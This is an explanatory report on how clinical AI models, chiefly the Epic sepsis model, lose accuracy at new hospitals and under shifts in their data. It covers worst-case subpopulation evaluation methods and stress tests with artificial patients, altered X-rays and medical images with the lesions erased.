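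The surge resembles the backlog of requests from Waymo's cars during the San Francisco power cut. One event raised demand at many hospitals at once, while the staff responding were already stretched. In Michigan Medicine's *Study of 24 U.S. hospitals shows onset of COVID-19 led to spike*, Singh said that even well-resourced hospitals have limited capacity to respond to such alerts. The University of Michigan paused its alerts in April 2020, between three and four weeks after its first COVID-19 hospitalisation, because nurses reported getting too many.

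### The revised Epic model

Epic released a second version of the model in 2022. It combines many decision trees instead of using one fixed set of weights, and it learns from cases identified by Sepsis-3 criteria instead of billing codes. Each health system can also retrain it on local records. By August 2025, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals used the second version, but more than 100 organisations still used the original.

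The 2026 study by Wong and colleagues is the largest test so far, with 227,091 encounters at four health systems. Each system had tuned the model to its own patients. To compare the systems, the researchers set the threshold at each one to catch 60% of sepsis cases.

| Health system | Encounters with sepsis | AUROC | Threshold | Flagged patients who had sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 5.9% | 0.82 | 14 | 13% |
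| Oregon Health & Science University | 7.1% | 0.85 | 29 | 26% |
| Emory Healthcare | 3.7% | 0.90 | 37 | 25% |
| MetroHealth | 2.2% | 0.92 | 35 | 20% |

The revised model beat the original at every site and threshold. It also depended less on doctors' actions. Its AUROC was still 0.80 to 0.90 when the researchers used only scores from before doctors first ordered antibiotics, a culture or a lactate test (a blood test that doctors often order when they suspect sepsis).

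The model still doesn't transfer between hospitals without adjustment. If Michigan had copied Emory's threshold of 37, it would have caught fewer than 60% of its sepsis cases. The model also gives no reliable score in a patient's first hour without a blood count, and the study excluded the 30% of Michigan's septic patients who met the criteria for sepsis before they had one.

The researchers also warn that live alerts may have made the model look more accurate than it was. The Sepsis-3 definition requires doctors to order cultures and antibiotics, so an alert that prompts those orders can help create the case it predicted. Sepsis rates did not rise after the hospitals switched models, which makes a large effect less likely.

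Dutta and colleagues avoided this problem by running the model without showing its scores to clinicians. Its AUROC fell from 0.89 to 0.75 when they used only scores from before the first lactate order, so some leakage may remain. But another measure of accuracy rose in the same test, which suggests that the restriction also left a sicker group of patients who were harder to tell apart.

The revised model looks much weaker when every score is counted instead of one per patient. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026) tested a version without local tuning on 31,951 hospitalisations in the Boston area. Using each patient's highest score, the AUROC was 0.86, with six false alerts for every true one. When the test was whether the latest scores each hour predicted sepsis in the next eight hours, the AUROC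 was 0.62, with 24 false alerts for every true one.

The second method is closer to what a nurse experiences, because alerts arrive throughout the stay and nobody knows in advance which score will be a patient's highest. Muting alerts for eight hours after each one reduced the AUROC to 0.53, apparently because an early false alert could silence a later correct one. Hour-by-hour results at the other health systems were higher, at 0.75 or above for sepsis within 4 to 12 hours. Local tuning may explain some of the difference, but the studies also calculated their averages differently.

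*A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* (2026) covered 22 studies of Epic's prediction tools at 34 sites. It found that the sepsis model's average AUROC was 0.65, below the range Epic had reported. Epic told TechTarget that most of the studies tested its first-generation models. That is a fair objection to judging the revised model by this figure, but the figure remains relevant to any hospital that still runs the original.

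### A model that lost accuracy in Berlin and one that kept it in Ohio

Sepsis models from other developers also perform worse outside the hospitals where they were built. *The Impact of Evaluation Strategy on Sepsis Prediction Model Performance Metrics* (2026) describes a neural network trained on US intensive-care records and applied, without retraining, to 40,132 stays in eight intensive-care units at Berlin's Charité hospital. Its AUROC fell from 0.84 to 0.67. At a threshold that caught 80% of the hours before sepsis, false alarms for patients without sepsis rose from one every four hours to more than one every two hours.

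In Berlin, 43% of patients received drugs to raise their blood pressure, compared with 13% in the US data, and sepsis was almost twice as common. The Berlin records also had no microbiology results, so the researchers inferred a suspected infection from at least three days of antibiotics. Some of the model's inputs indicated missing measurements, which may reflect a hospital's testing habits as well as a patient's health.

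The size of the fall also depends on how the model is evaluated. Patients who recover are easy to classify just before they leave, and including those hours raised the American score. When the researchers ended each non-septic patient's record at a point matched to a septic patient's onset, the fall shrank from 0.17 to 0.11.

Sepsis Watch, a neural network developed at Duke University Hospital in North Carolina, shows that a model can stay accurate outside the hospital where it was developed. Duke trained it on records from 2014 and 2015. *Evaluating sepsis watch generalizability through multisite external validation* (Valan, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) tested it on 205,005 encounters from 2020 and 2021 at four emergency departments in Ohio. Its AUROC was between 0.906 and 0.960, compared with 0.88 and 0.94 in two earlier tests at Duke.

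The Ohio result is encouraging, but it comes from emergency departments, where the task is easier because many patients are plainly not septic. In Massachusetts, the revised Epic model also did better in emergency departments than in intensive care, with AUROCs of 0.90 and 0.76 respectively. The Ohio data include two years of the pandemic, but the researchers did not report accuracy during each wave of infections.

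A stable AUROC does not guarantee that alerts will work equally well at every site. Valan and colleagues set the threshold at each Ohio site so that 20% of alerts were correct. At those thresholds, the model caught 76% of sepsis cases at the busiest department but only 27% at the one with the highest AUROC. Sepsis was probably rarer at that department, which had no hospital attached, so even a small false-alarm rate would have produced many false alerts for each true one.

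### Ordinary differences compared with the pandemic

Counting false alerts is a rough way to test whether rare conditions account for most of the expected harm in this case. Before the pandemic, the 24 hospitals had about 950 alerts a day. If 88% of them were false, as at Michigan, that is about 300,000 false alerts a year. Five weeks after the first COVID-19 case, the hospitals had about 550 more alerts a day. If all the extra alerts were false and the surge lasted ten weeks, the surge would have added fewer than 40,000 false alerts.

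An ordinary year would therefore have produced about eight times as many false alerts as the surge. If such a surge happens once in 20 years, each of its false alerts would have to do about 160 times as much harm as an ordinary one for the surge to match the total harm from false alerts in ordinary years. An alert that distracts an exhausted nurse during a pandemic is worse than one on a quiet ward, but a factor of 160 seems implausible.

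The comparison leaves out missed cases, because nobody measured how many the model missed during the surge. It also does not count deaths. Doctors may catch cases that the model misses, and the validations were not designed to measure whether the model saved lives.

The model already missed 67% of sepsis cases at Michigan in normal times, so the pandemic would have had to make it drastically worse to change the conclusion. Hospitals can also limit the damage from a sudden failure by switching off the alerts, as Michigan did, because doctors can still diagnose sepsis without them. A grid operator has no such option when power stations freeze. If hospital staff came to rely on a model so heavily that they no longer looked for sepsis themselves, a rare failure would do much more harm.

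The same fault affected many hospitals, as in a common-cause failure, because hundreds of them used the same model. But the condition that exposed the fault was simply use in a hospital where the model wasn't built, with its own patients and practices, and that condition was present from the first day at every hospital that bought it.

Ordinary shifts are also much easier to detect than rare ones. Michigan had about eight septic hospitalisations a day, so it would have had 100, among roughly 1,500 hospitalisations in total, in under two weeks. With that sample, the 95% margin of error around an AUROC of 0.63 is about 0.06, small enough to rule out even the lowest figure Epic had reported. A short silent trial at each hospital could have exposed the problem before any nurse received an alert. But a trial in the autumn of 2019 would not have detected the shift caused by COVID-19. For that,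 hospitals needed to monitor the number of alerts and have someone ready to turn them off.

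## Searching for the patient population on which a model does worst

Researchers measured the Epic sepsis model's performance at different hospitals by running it on each hospital's records. A developer with records from only one hospital can still estimate how a model would perform under some shifts that have not happened yet. Giving more weight to some kinds of patients in those records imitates a hospital where such patients are more common.

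Take a model whose patients fall into three groups:

| Group | Share of patients | Average loss |
|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 0.1 |
| B | 30% | 0.2 |
| C | 20% | 0.5 |

The average loss is 0.21. It rises if the shares shift towards group C and falls if they shift towards group A. *Parameter-Efficient Distributionally Robust Adaptation of Tabular Foundation Models under Subpopulation Shift* (2026) derives a limit on how much such shifts can change the average loss, for any number of groups.

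A developer who doesn't know which groups will grow can look for the worst subpopulation of a given size. The worst 30% of patients consists of all of group C and a third of group B, with an average loss of

(0.2 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.2) / 0.3 = 0.40

The average loss at another hospital also cannot exceed 0.40 if the model does as well on each kind of patient there as at the original hospital, and no kind is more than 1/0.3, or about 3.3, times as common there. The subpopulation size therefore determines how large a shift the limit covers, with a smaller size allowing a larger shift.

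The developer can also start from the highest acceptable loss. If that limit is 0.30, the model is acceptable for every subpopulation that contains at least 55% of the patients.

### Estimating the loss for each kind of patient

The search should choose patients by characteristics such as age and diagnosis, using the average loss for people with those characteristics. Few patients share exactly the same characteristics, so a second model has to estimate that average. Picking the individual patients with the highest losses would be simpler, but the result would mean little. If a model misclassifies 20% of patients, its worst 20% has an error rate of 100%, but no hospital's patients would consist only of people the model misclassifies.

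Li, Namkoong and Xia (2024), in *Evaluating Model Performance Under Worst-case Subpopulations*, applied this idea to warfarin, a blood thinner whose best dose can differ tenfold between patients. They used records of 4,788 patients whose doctors had found the right dose by trial and error. Earlier research had found that a simple linear model predicted the dose at least as well on average as more complicated ones. Li and colleagues tested whether this also held for the patients whose doses the models predicted worst.

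It was, at every subpopulation size they tried. But all four of their models did badly on small subpopulations, with a loss on the worst 5% of up to six times the average. They chose 5% because it matched the rarest combination of a racial group with an age of 50 or over, so the result covers any group that large, including ones nobody thought to list. Errors varied much more across combinations of age and race than across either alone, so checking the two separately would have missed some of the problem.

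Li and colleagues call the smallest subpopulation size with an acceptable loss a "certificate of robustness". It is weaker than the certificates for neural networks in grid operation because it is estimated from a sample and depends on how well the second model predicts losses.

### Choosing what may change

A search that can alter everything about the patients may answer the wrong question. Suppose half of a hospital's patients are older, and doctors order a blood test for half of each age group. A diagnostic model has these losses:

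| | Tested | Not tested |
|---|---|---|
| Younger patients | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| Older patients | 0.3 | 0.6 |

The worst half of the patients is the older half, with a loss of 0.45. This half represents a hospital with no younger patients. To learn what would happen if doctors ordered fewer tests, the developer has to keep the age mix fixed. The worst half then contains the untested patients of both age groups, and the loss is 0.40.

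Subbaswamy, Adams and Saria (2021), in *Evaluating Model Robustness and Stability to Dataset Shift*, introduced a method that makes this distinction. The user names the variables whose distribution must stay fixed, the variables that may change, and the share of patients to select. The method then works in effect as follows:

1. Divide the records into several parts and set one aside.
2. On the other parts, train a model to estimate the loss from the fixed and changeable variables.
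3. For each combination of fixed variables, find the cutoff that puts the chosen share of patients above it in estimated loss.
4. In the part set aside, select the patients above their cutoff and average their estimated losses.
5. Add the average difference between these patients' actual and estimated losses, to correct for errors in the estimates.
6. Repeat with each part set aside in turn, and average the results.

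Li and colleagues, who developed their own estimator at about the same time, dispute the proof behind the correction in step 5 and say that the correction doesn't remove the bias as intended. The disagreement is about how to treat the cutoff. The practical difference is probably small, because a small error in the cutoff moves only patients whose estimated losses are close to it across it, which barely changes the result.

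A more serious problem is that the selected patients may differ in ways the records don't show. If doctors skip the test for patients who look well, the untested patients in the data are healthier than those who would go untested under a stricter budget. The result predicts the effect of a new testing policy only if the variables held fixed include every important influence on both the doctor's decision and the outcome.

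### A test at a second hospital

Subbaswamy and colleagues tried the method on a sepsis model built from 278,947 emergency department visits to one hospital over four years. They kept demographics and sepsis status fixed and let the pattern of test orders change, using 10,000 patients held out for evaluation.

The researchers then compared the estimate with the model's actual accuracy at another hospital in the same network. The two hospitals had similar patients, but the first ordered the test for 11% of them and the second for 23%. The ordering rate was also 23% among the 39% of the first hospital's patients on whom the model did worst, so the researchers used the estimated accuracy for that group. The model's accuracy at the second hospital was close to this estimate and well within the 95% confidence interval.

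The close match is encouraging, but it comes from one pair of hospitals, and the researchers needed the second hospital's ordering rate to know which share to look up. It may also be partly luck. A worst-case estimate should usually be too pessimistic, since a real hospital has no reason to change its testing in the most harmful way. Accuracy is also a weak test here, because only 2.1% of patients had sepsis, so a model that never predicted it would be 97.9% accurate.

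The link between having sepsis and having the test weakened as the worst subsamples got smaller. The researchers concluded that the model would do worse at hospitals that test widely instead of selectively, which a developer could state in a warning label. However, even doubling the ordering rate reduced accuracy only slightly.

### From a worst subsample to named groups

A list of the patients in the worst subsample is hard to act on, so a later method, AFISP, describes those patients in words. In *A data-driven framework for identifying patient subgroups*, Subbaswamy, Sahiner and colleagues (2024) applied AFISP to a model that predicts which hospital patients will deteriorate. They used 60,998 hospital stays at five Johns Hopkins hospitals and let the search define groups by 91 features, mostly other illnesses.

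The model's AUROC was 0.986 overall and 0.919 in the worst 5%. AFISP took the worst 10%, where the AUROC fell below that of a simpler comparison model, and trained a classifier made of short rules to tell those patients from the rest. After statistical checks, 13 groups remained, including these:

| Group | Patients | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Anaemia and nonspecific lung disease | 562 | 0.81 |
| Sepsis and acute respiratory failure | 306 | 0.83 |
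| Sepsis | 1,361 | 0.91 |
| Transferred from a nursing facility | 3,035 | 0.93 |

Nine of AFISP's 13 groups involve more than one feature. An exhaustive search of the 34,716 groups defined by one or two features flagged 748, including all 13 of AFISP's, but many of these overlapped heavily. AFISP is faster and gives reviewers less to read, but it misses some groups. When the researchers planted one group on which the model did badly in simulated data, AFISP found it in 83% of runs and the exhaustive search found it in 95%.

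A model can have a low AUROC in a group without being at fault, because very ill patients are harder to rank, as with the Epic model. The researchers tested this for the group with anaemia and lung disease by retraining the model with more of these patients. AUROC rose for both the group and all patients, so at least part of the gap was correctable.

Changing the training method without adding data seems to help less. In *A comparison of approaches to improve worst-case predictive model performance*, Pfohl, Zhang and colleagues (2021) compared ways of training models on health records to do well on the worst-served group, and concluded that improving on standard practice may require more data or less noisy data. *LLM Embeddings Improve Test-time Adaptation to Tabular Y|X-Shifts* (2024) cites evidence that worst-case training is ineffective against real shifts in tabular data.

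Newer results are mixed. *Distributionally Robust Survival Models under Subpopulation Shift and Outlier Contamination* (2026) tests linear survival models on METABRIC, a breast cancer dataset. An existing worst-case method lowered the loss in the worst tail of patients from 6.43 to 5.83. But the model ranked patients in the worst group by survival only slightly better (0.583, up from 0.575, where 0.5 is guessing), and a measure of overall prediction error got worse.

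### Shifts described by a few parameters

The share of patients is an awkward shift budget because it has no direct medical meaning. *Evaluating Robustness to Dataset Shift via Parametric Robustness Sets* (Thams, Oberst and Sontag, 2022) showed this with a simulated example of laboratory testing. Half of the patients are sick, and doctors order a test for 73% of sick patients and 27% of healthy ones. A model that predicts who is sick from whether a test was ordered and its result has an accuracy of 75%.

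Selecting the worst 20% of patients, with the proportion of sick people fixed, is a more extreme shift than it sounds. Because 27% of healthy patients had the test and 27% of sick patients did not, the search can fill the whole subsample with these two groups. The subsample then represents a hospital where doctors test all the healthy patients and none of the sick ones.

Thams and colleagues instead describe the change in testing with two numbers:

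log-odds of a test = −1 + 2y + δ₀ + δ₁y

Here y is 1 for a sick patient and 0 for a healthy one, and the log-odds of a probability p is ln(p/(1 − p)). The number δ₀ changes the testing rate for everyone, and δ₁ adds a further change for sick patients. When both are zero, the formula gives the original rates of 27% and 73%.

Reweighting the records then gives the loss for any choice of the two numbers. For example, at δ₀ = −1 and δ₁ = 0, doctors test 12% of healthy patients and 50% of sick ones. Each untested sick patient gets a weight of 0.50/0.27, or about 1.9, and each tested sick patient gets 0.50/0.73, or about 0.7. This is the reweighting used in importance sampling, with hospital records in place of simulated trips.

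The developer can now rule out implausible shifts by limiting the numbers. Thams and colleagues tightened the limits in steps:

| Limit on the shift | Worst case | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| No shift allowed | Original testing | 75% |
| None | Every healthy patient tested, no sick patient tested | 16% |
| δ₁ between −1 and 1 | Nobody tested | 50% |
| δ₁ = 0, and overall testing falls by at most 20 percentage points | Fewer tests for sick and healthy patients alike | 69% |

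The accuracy of 16% describes an unrealistic hospital, where doctors tend to order tests for healthy patients and not for sick ones. Because the model treats a test order as a sign of disease, it classifies all the untested sick patients as healthy and most of the tested healthy ones as sick. The figure of 69% is more useful because budget cuts or a shortage of supplies could plausibly reduce testing for everyone.

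Thams and colleagues suggest working with medical experts to judge whether the testing rates in each worst case are realistic. But a developer could keep tightening the limits until the result looked good. Differences between real hospitals are a better guide. In the sepsis study, ordering rates of 11% and 23% occurred within a single network, which suggests that a limit ruling out a twofold change would be too tight.

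### A quadratic approximation

Two parameters are few enough to try many combinations, but a realistic shift may have dozens. The reweighted loss can then have many separate peaks, and finding the highest is generally infeasible. For small shifts, Thams and colleagues replace it with a quadratic approximation:

loss(δ) ≈ loss(0) + g·δ + ½ δᵀHδ

Here δ is the list of shift parameters, g holds the slopes of the loss at zero shift, and H holds its curvatures. Both g and H come from the original data without reweighting. In the testing example, the slope depends on how much higher the loss is for untested patients than for otherwise similar tested ones. Standard algorithms can quickly find the maximum of such a function within a limit on the size of δ, even when the function has several peaks.

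If only δ₀ changes in the testing example, the approximate error rate works out at

0.252 − 0.024δ₀ + 0.037δ₀²

The approximation is good for modest shifts but can be badly wrong for large ones. At δ₀ = −1.05, the limit in the last row of the table, it gives an accuracy of 68%, close to the true 69%. At δ₀ = −3, it gives 34%, while the true accuracy is 55%.

Thams and colleagues also tested the search on computer-generated faces, with 31 parameters. For small shifts, it took 0.01 seconds, compared with 2.14 seconds for a search that used reweighting, and found a more damaging shift in 96% of simulations. When the allowed shift was five times as large, it predicted an accuracy of 47% under the shift it found, but the true accuracy was 65%, and reweighting estimated 63%.

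Using reweighting for the search as well gave a far worse prediction, 13% instead of the true 60%. A search over many shifts tends to select one where a few heavily weighted records happen to have large errors. It is therefore safer to search with the approximation and then estimate the loss by reweighting.

### The worst case for a decision

All these searches look for the largest prediction error, but hospitals use predictions to make decisions, and an error that doesn't change a decision may do no harm. *Decision-Focused Evaluation of Worst-Case Distribution Shift* (Ren, Byun and Wilder, 2024) gives the example of an emergency department with a limited supply of a treatment.

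Suppose patients need the treatment if their severity score is above 80. People with back pain score between 10 and 50, and the model's predictions for them are typically off by 20 points. People with pneumonia score between 60 and 100, and the predictions are off by 8. A search for the largest prediction error selects a population of back pain patients, even though almost every decision about them is right because none of them needs the treatment. To find the population with the most bad decisions, the search should select pneumonia patients, since an error of 8 points can easily lead to treating the wrong person.

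Whether a patient gets the treatment also depends on who else is there that day. A misjudged patient who would still get it on a quiet day may lose it to someone else on a busy one. Patients also don't arrive independently, since one case of respiratory illness makes others on the same day more likely. The method therefore allows two kinds of shift, with a separate limit on the size of each. It first reweights the patients within each day to make that day's decisions as bad as possible, then gives more weight to the worst days.

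This is a hard optimisation problem because each patient's effect depends on the others, so Ren and colleagues use an approximate algorithm. In groups of eight people, it usually reached more than 80% of the loss found by a conventional solver. The loss it finds is only a lower bound on the worst case.

Their experiments used US census data, with states in place of days and a limited benefit in place of a treatment. In one task, a decision maker gave the benefit to the people most likely to have low incomes, according to a model's predictions. On average, the shift that most reduced the model's accuracy caused only 14% as much decision loss as the shift that was worst for the decision. A safety check based on accuracy would have missed most of the possible harm. These experiments did not cover scarce hospital care, where the gap could be larger or smaller.

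### Do the predictions come true?

A worst-case estimate is hard to check, because a model can later do better than the estimate without the estimate being wrong. It is easier to check whether the estimates rank models correctly. Li and colleagues did this with satellite images instead of patients. They compared four models on images from before 2014, then looked at how the models did on images from 2016 to 2018.

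A model trained to ignore regional differences had the lowest average loss on the older images, but a model based on CLIP, a network that had learned from 400 million captioned pictures, did best on its worst subpopulation. The CLIP model was right on 56% of the later images, compared with 51% to 53% for the others. All four models did worst on the later images from Africa, where the CLIP model was right 38% of the time and the others 31% to 33%. Ranking the models by their worst subpopulation therefore picked the right one, though the researchers had included CLIP because earlier work had already shown it to be robust.

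In medicine, the closest comparisons are between places or kinds of patients rather than dates. The sepsis study used a second hospital. *Counterfactual Stress Testing for Image Classification Models* (2026) found a correlation of 0.95 between predicted and real changes in performance on medical images, but it used artificially altered images.

*ODP-Bench* (2025) found that current methods for predicting a model's performance on new data fail when groups differ by a strong but misleading correlation, such as a background that usually appears with one kind of object. The link between test orders and disease could mislead a medical model in a similar way.

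*Auto-MD-bench* (2026) evaluated AI agents that build medical prediction models by themselves. The agents rarely made even simple checks: they compared performance by age or sex in only 6 of 168 valid experiments. When their sepsis models moved to a new hospital, scores fell to between 41% and 63% of their original level, but scores on some other tasks barely changed.

### Small groups and missing patients

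A smaller subpopulation provides less data for measuring the model's loss. The worst 5% of the warfarin patients is only about 240 people. If a developer checks 1,000 groups of 50 patients each, and the model's true error rate is 10% in all of them, about three groups will show an error rate of 24% or more by chance. Measuring the error again on patients not used in the search removes this exaggeration, but the estimate will still be imprecise.

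Small groups can also make a model look safer than it is. The second model, which estimates the loss for each kind of patient, tends to predict losses close to the average for rare kinds. If a few dozen patients with an unusual illness have very high losses, the search may therefore miss them. Subbaswamy and colleagues warn that the estimated worst-case loss may then be too low unless the dataset is very large.

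More records of the same kind can fix these problems, but they cannot make up for a kind of patient missing from the data. If the data contain nobody with HIV, no reweighting can show how the model performs on such patients. Records from an emergency department cannot show how a model would perform in intensive care, because some events in intensive care never happen in an emergency department.

*PhysioTRACE* (2026) tests whether models that use physiological signals rely on where a recording came from. If most sick patients in the data come from one source, the test reweights the records so that most sick patients come from another, while keeping the overall proportions of sick patients and of patients from each source the same. The test needs at least some sick and some healthy patients from each source, and a dataset may lack one of these combinations.

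*Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026) points out that even when the records cover every kind of patient in a new population, reweighting works only if patients with the same recorded characteristics fare the same there as in the original population. A new treatment could violate that condition, as the lockdowns did for electricity demand.

Patient records sometimes lack outcomes. For example, a hospital may learn who had a disease only among the patients its doctors chose to test. *Beyond the Training Distribution* (2026) developed an estimator that accounts for both this selection and a change in population. In healthcare experiments, the estimator tracked a model's performance in the new population more reliably than methods that account for only one of the two.

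To test a model on kinds of patients missing from the records, a tester needs information from other sources. Wasserstein methods can change a record to values that no patient in the data has, and developers can generate artificial patients, but someone still has to know enough about the missing patients to judge which of the altered records and artificial patients are realistic.

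## Testing medical models on artificial patients and images

Reweighting cannot create a kind of patient that the records lack, so some researchers construct the missing cases. They start from a real patient's data, change some measurements or part of an image, and check whether the model's output changes as it should. This lets them test cases unlike any in the records, but they have to decide what the right output is, because an artificial patient has no real outcome.

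### Pushing vital signs to dangerous levels

Pias, Afrose and colleagues, in *Low responsiveness of machine learning models to critical or deteriorating health conditions*, published in *Communications Medicine* in 2025, tested models that use 48 hours of intensive-care measurements to predict whether a patient will die in hospital. They made 177,507 artificial patients, most of them as follows:

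1. Choose a real patient who survived and had healthy vital signs. Five such patients supplied almost all the cases.
2. Pick one or more vital signs, such as blood pressure, blood glucose, breathing rate or body temperature.
3. Replace the readings with 48 hourly ones at a dangerously high or low level, within the range found in the original data.
4. Leave the rest of the record as it was.
5. Label the result a death, because the readings stay in a range that the medical literature considers critical.

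A program created another 12 artificial patients by repeatedly changing a healthy patient's record in whichever direction most increased a model's error. This is the upward step of the worst-case generator described earlier, without the penalty for distance. The resulting patients get steadily worse over the 48 hours.

The three main models were trained on 21,139 stays in the MIMIC-III intensive-care database, 13.2% of which ended in death. They were a logistic regression, an LSTM (a neural network that processes the measurements hour by hour) and a channel-wise LSTM, which processes each measurement separately before combining them.

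| Critical cases recognised | Logistic regression | LSTM | Channel-wise LSTM |
|---|---|---|---|
| One dangerous vital sign | 37.7% | 37.8% | 22.4% |
| Several dangerous vital signs | 6.2% | 45.7% | 69.3% |
| Steadily worsening patients | 4 of 12 | 8 of 12 | 4 of 12 |

The mortality models failed to recognise 66% of the injuries in the artificial cases, but the share depended on the model and the test. The LSTM had an advantage with the artificial patients whose condition worsened, because the program had followed the LSTM's gradient to create them.

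Some of the errors are strange. For example, the channel-wise LSTM gave one patient with a moderate brain injury a 58% risk of death, but gave only a 1% risk to a patient with the same eye and verbal responses and a worse motor response.

The logistic regression's errors are easier to explain. Its weights are fixed, so its predicted risk can either rise or fall as a vital sign increases, but it can't be high at both extremes. Suppose a patient's risk is 10% at 37°C, and each extra degree lowers the log-odds by 0.5. The predicted risk would be 45% at 33°C but only 1.5% with a fever of 41°C. In one test where all six vital signs were dangerously high, the real model predicted a lower risk in every case than it did for the healthy patient.

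An ordinary test set would probably not reveal this, because it comes from the same records as the training data. Pias and colleagues measured an average Wasserstein distance of 12.4 between the training and test data, compared with 33.4 between the training data and the artificial patients with several abnormal vital signs.

A neural network that predicts five-year survival from breast cancer had similar gaps. It never raised an alert for a large tumour alone, but it recognised at least 90% of cases in which tumour size, lymph node involvement and cancer grade were all severe.

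### Why retraining changed little

Pias and colleagues retrained the LSTM to give deaths more influence, either by weighting recorded deaths more heavily or by adding synthetic ones. The programs SMOTE and AdaSyn created the synthetic deaths by interpolating between similar patients who died. Neither approach helped much, and some of the model's responses got worse. With SMOTE, the LSTM still predicted low risks for patients with critically high breathing rates, temperatures and blood pressures.

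Like reweighting, interpolation cannot produce values outside the range of the original data. If two patients who died took 24 and 30 breaths a minute, interpolating between them can create a patient who took 27 but not one who took 45.

A transformer, a newer kind of neural network, responded better than the LSTM. It recognised both very high and very low systolic blood pressure, but still missed very slow breathing and high fever. Pias and colleagues suggest building medical knowledge directly into the system, for example with fixed rules that catch obvious emergencies before the model processes them. Such rules would be easy to write for a single reading, but much harder for a pattern that develops over two days.

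### Changing the scanner but keeping the patient

*Counterfactual Stress Testing for Image Classification Models* applies the same idea to X-rays. A counterfactual image shows how a patient's X-ray might have looked if another scanner had taken it, or if the patient's recorded sex were different. A variational autoencoder produces it in three steps:

1. Compress the image into a code, taking account of the scanner and recorded sex.
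2. Change the scanner or sex, and keep the code.
3. Rebuild the image from the code and the new label.

Since the code doesn't change, the patient's anatomy should mostly stay the same. Testers more often blur, brighten or sharpen images. Those changes don't represent any particular scanner, and developers commonly use similar ones in training, so a model may handle them well and still fail on a new scanner.

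The researchers trained pneumonia classifiers on PadChest, a collection of over 160,000 chest X-rays, using images from only one scanner manufacturer or one sex. They compared the change in performance on counterfactual images of the other group with the change on real images of that group. The real images matched the original test set in patients' ages and the share with pneumonia. They also used EMBED, a dataset of over 290,000 mammograms, to test breast density classifiers on three scanners absent from the training data.

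For shifts in recorded sex, the counterfactual images predicted the direction of the real change in 83% of model and shift combinations. The figure was 100% for changes of chest scanner, alone or combined with sex, and 96% for mammograms.

The table shows the average error in the predicted change for some of these shifts. The chest figures are in average precision, a score from 0 to 1 that is higher when the model ranks patients with pneumonia ahead of those without it. The mammogram figures are in AUROC.

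| Shift to predict | Counterfactual images | Best of five simple alterations |
|---|---|---|
| Chest: male patients | 0.013 | 0.018 |
| Chest: female patients | 0.011 | 0.017 |
| Chest: Philips scanner | 0.017 | 0.041 |
| Chest: IDC scanner | 0.032 | 0.031 |
| Chest: women on IDC scanner | 0.032 | 0.083 |
| Mammogram: Senograph 2000D | 0.031 | 0.033 |
| Mammogram: Lorad Selenia | 0.007 | 0.004 |
| Mammogram: Clearview CSm | 0.003 | 0.013 |

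The last column overstates how well the simple alterations would do in practice, because a tester wouldn't know in advance which of the five would come closest. Even so, an error of 0.03 matters for pneumonia, because random guessing gives an average precision equal to the share of patients with the disease, which was only 2% to 7% in these groups.

The method was better at predicting the effect of changing scanners than at ranking classifiers. Predicted and real changes had a correlation of 0.93 across chest scanners, but a rank correlation (Kendall's τ) of only 0.49, meaning about three-quarters of pairs were in the right order. The correlation may be high largely because performance fell on one scanner and rose on the other.

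The generator was also trained on images from the target scanners, though not on the diagnoses for those images. A hospital could therefore use the method when it has many images from a new scanner and few confirmed diagnoses, but not before the scanner has produced any images. The method also assumes that the scanners cause the differences between their images. If a hospital used one scanner mainly for its sickest patients, the generator might learn to add signs of illness along with that scanner's image contrast.

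### Questions with the image missing or altered

Multimodal models accept images as well as text, and developers often report their scores on medical exam questions. In *The Illusion of Readiness*, Gu, Fu and colleagues (2025) selected 175 questions from the *New England Journal of Medicine* that clinicians agreed require the image to answer. Each had five options, so random guessing would average 20%.

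| Change to the options | GPT-5 with the image | GPT-5 without it |
|---|---|---|
| None | 66.3% | 37.7% |
| Put in a different order | 70.9% | 32.0% |
| All four wrong options replaced with irrelevant ones | 90.9% | 20.0% |

Without the image, GPT-5 scored almost twice as high as guessing would, but it no longer did so once the familiar wrong options were removed. It had probably relied on associations between questions and sets of options, or memorised some of the questions, many of which are online. The effect of reordering is less certain because it amounts to only ten questions.

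GPT-4o scored 3.4% without the image because it usually refused to answer. Refusing would be the safest response in a clinic, but it counts as a failure when models are scored on accuracy.

Gu and colleagues also replaced the images in 40 questions so that a different option became correct. GPT-5's accuracy fell from 83.3% to 51.7%, though some of the new images may have been harder to interpret.

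Slightly newer models had the same weakness. In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) found that four models, including GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro, kept on average 70% to 80% of their accuracy across six benchmarks when the images were missing. Models often described the missing images in detail, and the medical images they invented tended to show disease. If a photograph fails to upload, a patient could therefore be diagnosed with melanoma.

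Removing the whole image is a crude test because a model may detect that the image is missing. Gurram, Challagulla and colleagues (2026), in *Answers of vision-language models persist after lesions are erased from medical images*, erased only the lesion, such as a polyp or tumour, and filled the gap with artificial tissue. They also made a control image by applying the same kind of edit elsewhere and leaving the lesion intact. A model that answers "absent" whenever an image looks edited would get the control wrong.

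| Model | Correct when the lesion is there | Still reports an erased lesion | Reports a finding on an unedited lesion-free image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 87.4% | 41.1% | 9.0% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 85.6% | 52.1% | 23.3% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 88.6% | 58.9% | 27.8% |
| MedScope-4B | 84.9% | 9.6% | 7.6% |

None of the nine commercial models in the study reported a finding on a blank grey image, and all returned a request for a better image. This may be a real improvement on the older models, though the instructions explicitly allowed such a request. On images with the lesions erased, the models still reported between 41.1% and 61.6% of those lesions, even though their accuracy on images with lesions was similar.

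Gurram and colleagues trained a small model, MedScope-4B, on edited images like those in the test. Its advantage disappeared on unedited frames from colonoscopy videos, where it distinguished frames with and without polyps no better than the model it was built from. Adding unedited images to the training improved its performance on these frames. Training on artificial cases can therefore raise a model's score on a stress test without making it better at its real task.

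### Could the artificial patient exist?

The main objection to these tests is that a model may fail only on patients who could never exist. Someone who breathes far too fast for two days is unlikely to keep a normal heart rate throughout. A tester who raises only diastolic blood pressure to 130 in a patient whose systolic pressure is 115 creates an impossible patient, because systolic pressure is always higher than diastolic.

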